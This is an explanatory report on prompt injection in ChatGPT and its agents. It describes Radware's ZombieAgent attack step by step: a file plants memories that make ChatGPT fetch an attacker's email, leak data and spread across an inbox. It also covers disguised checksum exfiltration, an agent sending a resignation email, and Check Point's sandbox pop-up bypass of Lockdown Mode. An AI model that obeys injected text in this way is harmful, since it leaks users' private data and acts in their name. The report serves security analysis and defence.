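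OpenAI had also separated memory from connectors. As Radware describes it, ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat once it had used a connector, so a hostile email could not plant a lasting instruction. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's address that came from a memory. But the separation worked in only one direction. ChatGPT could still read its memories first and use a connector afterwards, and an uploaded file could still write memories. The attack used both gaps:

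1. The user gives ChatGPT a file from the attacker. Instructions in the file store two memories. One makes ChatGPT read an email with a particular subject line, and carry out its instructions, whenever the user sends a message. The other makes it save any sensitive information the user shares.
2. The attacker sends the user an email with that subject line. It contains the prepared addresses and says what to steal.
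3. The user starts a new chat and asks about anything at all. ChatGPT reads its memories, fetches the email through the Gmail connector and leaks the data before it answers.

The memories contain no web address, so the ban on opening addresses from memory never applies. The attacker could presumably also change the task later by sending another email with the same subject.

The attack depended on a file's ability to write memories. Rehberger had reported this ability sixteen months earlier, and OpenAI had classed it as a model safety issue. Radware also used it to alter a user's stored medical history, after which ChatGPT gave harmful advice. Restricting links would not prevent this second attack, because it sends no data out of the account.

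In another version, the hostile email had ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and leak them to Radware's server, which sent the same email to each address. This could spread the attack through an organisation.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* includes no comment from OpenAI.

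Radware's timeline does not explain the fix. *Radware's ZombieAgent Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a brief summary from Particle News, states that ChatGPT would now open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it directly. It adds, without giving details, that OpenAI tightened how connectors and memory behave. The link rule is consistent with the web index check that OpenAI described later in January. The rule would block a list of addresses that an attacker had just created, but not one whose pages OpenAI's crawler had already found.

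### Memory and connectors in 2026

OpenAI has since allowed memory to draw on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to its 2026 help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. However, OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that some app calls, sensitive sources and connected content "can block new Memory writes". It does not list which ones, so an outsider cannot tell from the page whether a given email or document could still plant a memory.

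Checking for planted memories may also have become harder. Rehberger advised users to review their stored memories regularly, which was simple when ChatGPT kept them as a list. The newer version of memory shows a summary instead, and OpenAI warns on its help page that the summary may leave out details and sources. To remove a piece of information completely, a user must delete it from the summary and from every chat, file or connected app that contains it. Temporary chats do not create or update memories, and users can start one that does not use existing memories.

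OpenAI still distinguishes safety from security, but a safety report can now earn a reward. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose real risks but do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme accepts reports of an attacker's text hijacking a user's agent and making it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme covers connectors and pays up to $7,500.

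To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. The email OpenAI reprinted would narrowly qualify by OpenAI's measurement. Rehberger's Google Doc attack from May 2024 might qualify if OpenAI accepted a false memory as harmful, but his web page attack probably would not, because it worked only occasionally.

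## What OpenAI has said about prompt injection since the Atlas browser

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode let ChatGPT click, type and open pages in the user's own browser, where the user might be signed in to email, work files and a bank. An agent that followed instructions on a hostile page could act in the user's name as well as leak data.

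### How permanent OpenAI considers the problem

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, addressed the risk in a post on X in October 2025, the day after Atlas launched. He wrote that OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and had added systems to detect and block attacks, but that prompt injection remained "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

In *Understanding prompt injections*, published on 7 November 2025, OpenAI called prompt injection a type of social engineering, which means attacks that deceive people instead of breaking into software. The company said it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", though it expected them to put serious effort into it. OpenAI can only count the attacks it notices, so the true number may be higher.

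OpenAI made its strongest statement on 22 December 2025, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It added that the nature of the problem makes it "challenging" to give deterministic guarantees, which would hold every time, whatever text the model reads.

In its post of 11 March 2026 on designing agents, OpenAI argued that developers should design systems to limit the harm when manipulation succeeds, because they cannot count on recognising every attack. OpenAI ended the post by predicting that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a person does, but added that using such a model is not always feasible or worth the cost.

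OpenAI has not called the problem permanent in any of these statements. In the December prediction, "unlikely" leaves room for a solution, and "fully" allows for nearly all attacks to fail one day. In the same post, OpenAI said it expected to reduce the real-world risk materially and aimed to build an agent that people could trust like a security-aware colleague. The March prediction is compatible with this, because people fall for scams, and a model that did better than they do could still be fooled. In early December 2026, OpenAI still described prompt injection as "a challenging research problem" on its *Lockdown Mode* help page.

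Two weeks before OpenAI's December post, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had issued a stronger warning. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not separate instructions from data. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its greater privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary one, but David C argued that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. He wrote that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, but OpenAI left that decision largely to its users.

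### Controls that depend on the user

Atlas gave users three main protections. In logged-out mode, the agent worked without access to the user's accounts. The agent also asked for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. On sensitive sites, Watch Mode required the user to keep the tab open and watch the agent, which was supposed to pause if the user moved away.

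Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, reviewed each of these measures. He thought logged-out mode was very smart, since an agent without access to an account cannot expose it. He was much more worried about logged-in mode, which Stuckey recommended for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". He thought this left security decisions to users, an unfair burden for almost anyone. A trusted site can also contain text written by strangers, and OpenAI's own November examples include hostile instructions in a review and in an email.

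Watch Mode did not start when Willison tried it on GitHub and on a banking site, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. This was one informal test in the browser's first days, but it showed that users could not assume the protection was active.

Willison also doubted that guardrails could be good enough, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also improve their odds by learning from their failures. But Willison welcomed OpenAI's plan to detect attack campaigns and block them quickly. OpenAI can watch for new patterns across all its users, so a successful attack may not work for long, although this would not protect the first victims.

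Stuckey had compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when everyone had to learn to use computers responsibly. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses, and that phones had fared better because they tightly restrict what software can do.

George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that most people who download browsers like Atlas do not understand what they are sharing and are "not really opting in knowingly". *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI responded to a request for comment by referring Nolan to Stuckey's post.

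### An AI trained to attack the agent

OpenAI's December post announced a security update for Atlas, prompted by attacks that the company had discovered with an AI attacker of its own. OpenAI trained this attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The search for an attack runs in a loop:

1. The attacker writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
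2. The simulator works out how the Atlas agent would behave if it came across that text.
3. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection.
4. After several rounds, it commits to a final version.

The record is far more informative than a pass or fail result, and it gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI reported that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the updated model to all Atlas users.

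One of the attacks began with a hostile email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls the example hypothetical, but OpenAI presented it as a concrete exploit that its attacker had found and that the company had used to strengthen Atlas.

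The example also shows the limits of OpenAI's advice to users. OpenAI recommended giving the agent specific requests rather than asking it to deal with all one's email, but the request in the example, to draft an out-of-office reply, was specific. OpenAI also wrote that agents are designed to ask before sending an email, yet its account of the resignation does not mention the agent asking for confirmation.

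In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, said that such testing "can catch obvious failures" but does not change the underlying dynamic. He wanted much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. He probably underrated what OpenAI's method can find, since an attack that unfolds over a hundred steps is hardly an obvious failure. His main objection still holds, because finding many attacks does not show that none are left. OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before and after the update, so the improvement is hard to judge. Nolan also quotes Stuckey as saying OpenAI was investing heavily in automated testing and rapid response to stay ahead of attackers.

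### Sources, sinks and the comparison with scams

By March 2026 OpenAI was placing more emphasis on limiting what a manipulated agent could do. It used source-sink analysis, a method borrowed from ordinary security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a link or sending a message. An attack needs both, so engineers can stop it by guarding the sink even when the source has already influenced the model. Safe Url, the check on outgoing addresses, guards one kind of sink.

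Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had described a similar combination nine months earlier: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. His version is specific to data theft, while OpenAI's also covers the resignation email, which caused harm even though no data was stolen.

OpenAI explained its approach by comparing the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can give and flags suspicious messages to limit the harm.

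The comparison explains why filters are not enough. A filter can look for known phrases, but a plausible email about a company restructuring need not contain any. OpenAI wrote that "AI firewalls", which try to classify text as hostile before an agent sees it, do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because the task becomes as hard as detecting a lie. In November the company had listed AI monitors that "identify and block" prompt injections among its defences. The two statements are compatible if the monitors are one of several layers, but the later statement gives users less reason to rely on the monitors.

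The comparison is weaker on who bears the risk. A shop that lets its staff issue refunds sets the limit and loses the money when a customer cheats. With ChatGPT, OpenAI sets most of the limits, but the user loses the private email or the job. Srini Devadas, a professor at MIT, said in Fortune that "if attackers can trick the AI assistant, it is as if you were tricked". The victim of an ordinary scam can read the message and may become suspicious, but in a prompt injection attack the user may never see the injected text.

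Stuckey compared the ideal agent to a trusted friend. Willison pointed out that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, but an AI system cannot be held accountable. Attackers can also test an attack on their own copy of ChatGPT until it works, then send it to many people who use the same model, which they cannot do with human targets.

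### A test of ChatGPT and the model without it

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) compared ChatGPT with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used without ChatGPT's surrounding protections through the API that developers use to build on OpenAI's models. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o a fake secret, a rule against disclosing it, and a web page to summarise. Mock tools recorded anything the model tried to send, so no data left the machine.

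GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack every time. But when the page presented the secret as a routine technical part of the task, such as a checksum, the most effective wordings succeeded in all 20 trials. Five paraphrases of the checksum attack had success rates from 0% to 100%, but an attacker who tried three of them at random would have had a 96% chance that at least one worked.

Rahman and Kim then put hostile pages online, gave ChatGPT a fake secret in conversation, and asked it to summarise the pages. ChatGPT left the secret out of its reply in all 48 valid trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends up to 7.4%. If that were the true rate and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once slightly more than half the time.

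Rahman and Kim declined to say why ChatGPT did better. It may have used a different underlying model, a filter in its browsing tool, a separate detector or a stricter system prompt. Leaks in a reply may also be the easiest kind to filter, and they were the only leaks the researchers counted in ChatGPT, which they tested without a connector. GPT-4o, by contrast, had a tool for sending data to an outside address. The result is encouraging for someone who asks ChatGPT to summarise a page, but it is weak evidence about an agent that can read an inbox and open links.

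The researchers also compared defences on a small open model from Meta. The disguised attacks still succeeded 32.5% of the time after the model was trained with a published method for resisting injection. The leaks stopped when the researchers split the agent in two, so that the part that read the page never held the secret and the part that used tools never saw the page. The split agent still completed nine of ten harmless tasks. A detector flagged every disguised attack, but the researchers had told it exactly what to look for. These results support OpenAI's March argument for restricting what a deceived model can do.

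### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI had already applied the strictest form of that argument in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features that could let data leak out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations on enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and smaller business accounts. The table is based on OpenAI's help page as of early December 2026.

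| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in replies | May not appear; none fetched from the web |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, but uploaded files still work |
| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
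| Connected apps, managed workplaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory and file uploads | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

Stored pages also prevent the letter-by-letter leaks that the web index check still allows. When ChatGPT reads a copy inside OpenAI's network, the attacker's server receives no request, so the attacker can't tell which page ChatGPT chose.

OpenAI described these restrictions as deterministic, which it had struggled to achieve in defences against prompt injection itself. They can be deterministic because turning off a feature does not depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI said it disables some features entirely when it cannot provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". Users who keep Deep Research and agent mode therefore rely on defences that usually work but are not guaranteed to. OpenAI labels some network features "Elevated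 Risk" and plans to remove the label once it has reduced the risk enough for general use.

Willison (2026) praised Lockdown Mode because it blocks the route by which data could leave, without asking an AI system to judge what is safe. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined attacker. Stuckey replied in effect that Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone" and that its drawbacks are worth accepting for people at higher risk. That is a reasonable case for making it optional, but it does not contradict Willison's point about the default settings.

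OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answers, and that it cannot guarantee against data leaks. Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat. If a hostile file can still plant a memory, that memory could take effect in a chat where the setting is off.

Check Point bypassed Lockdown Mode without using any of the features OpenAI had switched off. ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page whose code appears in a chat. It runs the preview in a sandbox, which cannot read the rest of the app or contact outside sites without the user's consent. According to The Hacker News, ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window from the preview, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups. Check Point placed another frame inside the preview and found an unmodified version of the pop-up function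 there. A window opened from that frame ran outside the sandbox and could send chat data to an attacker.

The attack could start from a malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. In the desktop app it could run without a click. The attacker also controlled what the new window displayed and could show a fake ChatGPT update that installed malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point made it public in November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI applied the fix on its servers.

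Unlike prompt injection, this was an ordinary software bug with a conventional fix. OpenAI had blocked the known routes for leaking data, but the preview feature contained another, which showed that a deterministic restriction blocks only the routes its designers have thought of.

### After Atlas

OpenAI no longer offers Atlas. It announced the closure in July 2026, and the browser was due to stop working on 9 August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas no longer receives updates. The risk of prompt injection remains. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT desktop app gained a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files, along with a second browser on OpenAI's servers where agents work remotely.

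In September OpenAI introduced dots, personal agents that can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot is always on, has its own computer, and works across the apps its user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. Watch Mode in Atlas relied on a person keeping the tab open, but a dot may read a stranger's email while its user is away, so the rules and the separate check have to stop bad actions without anyone watching.
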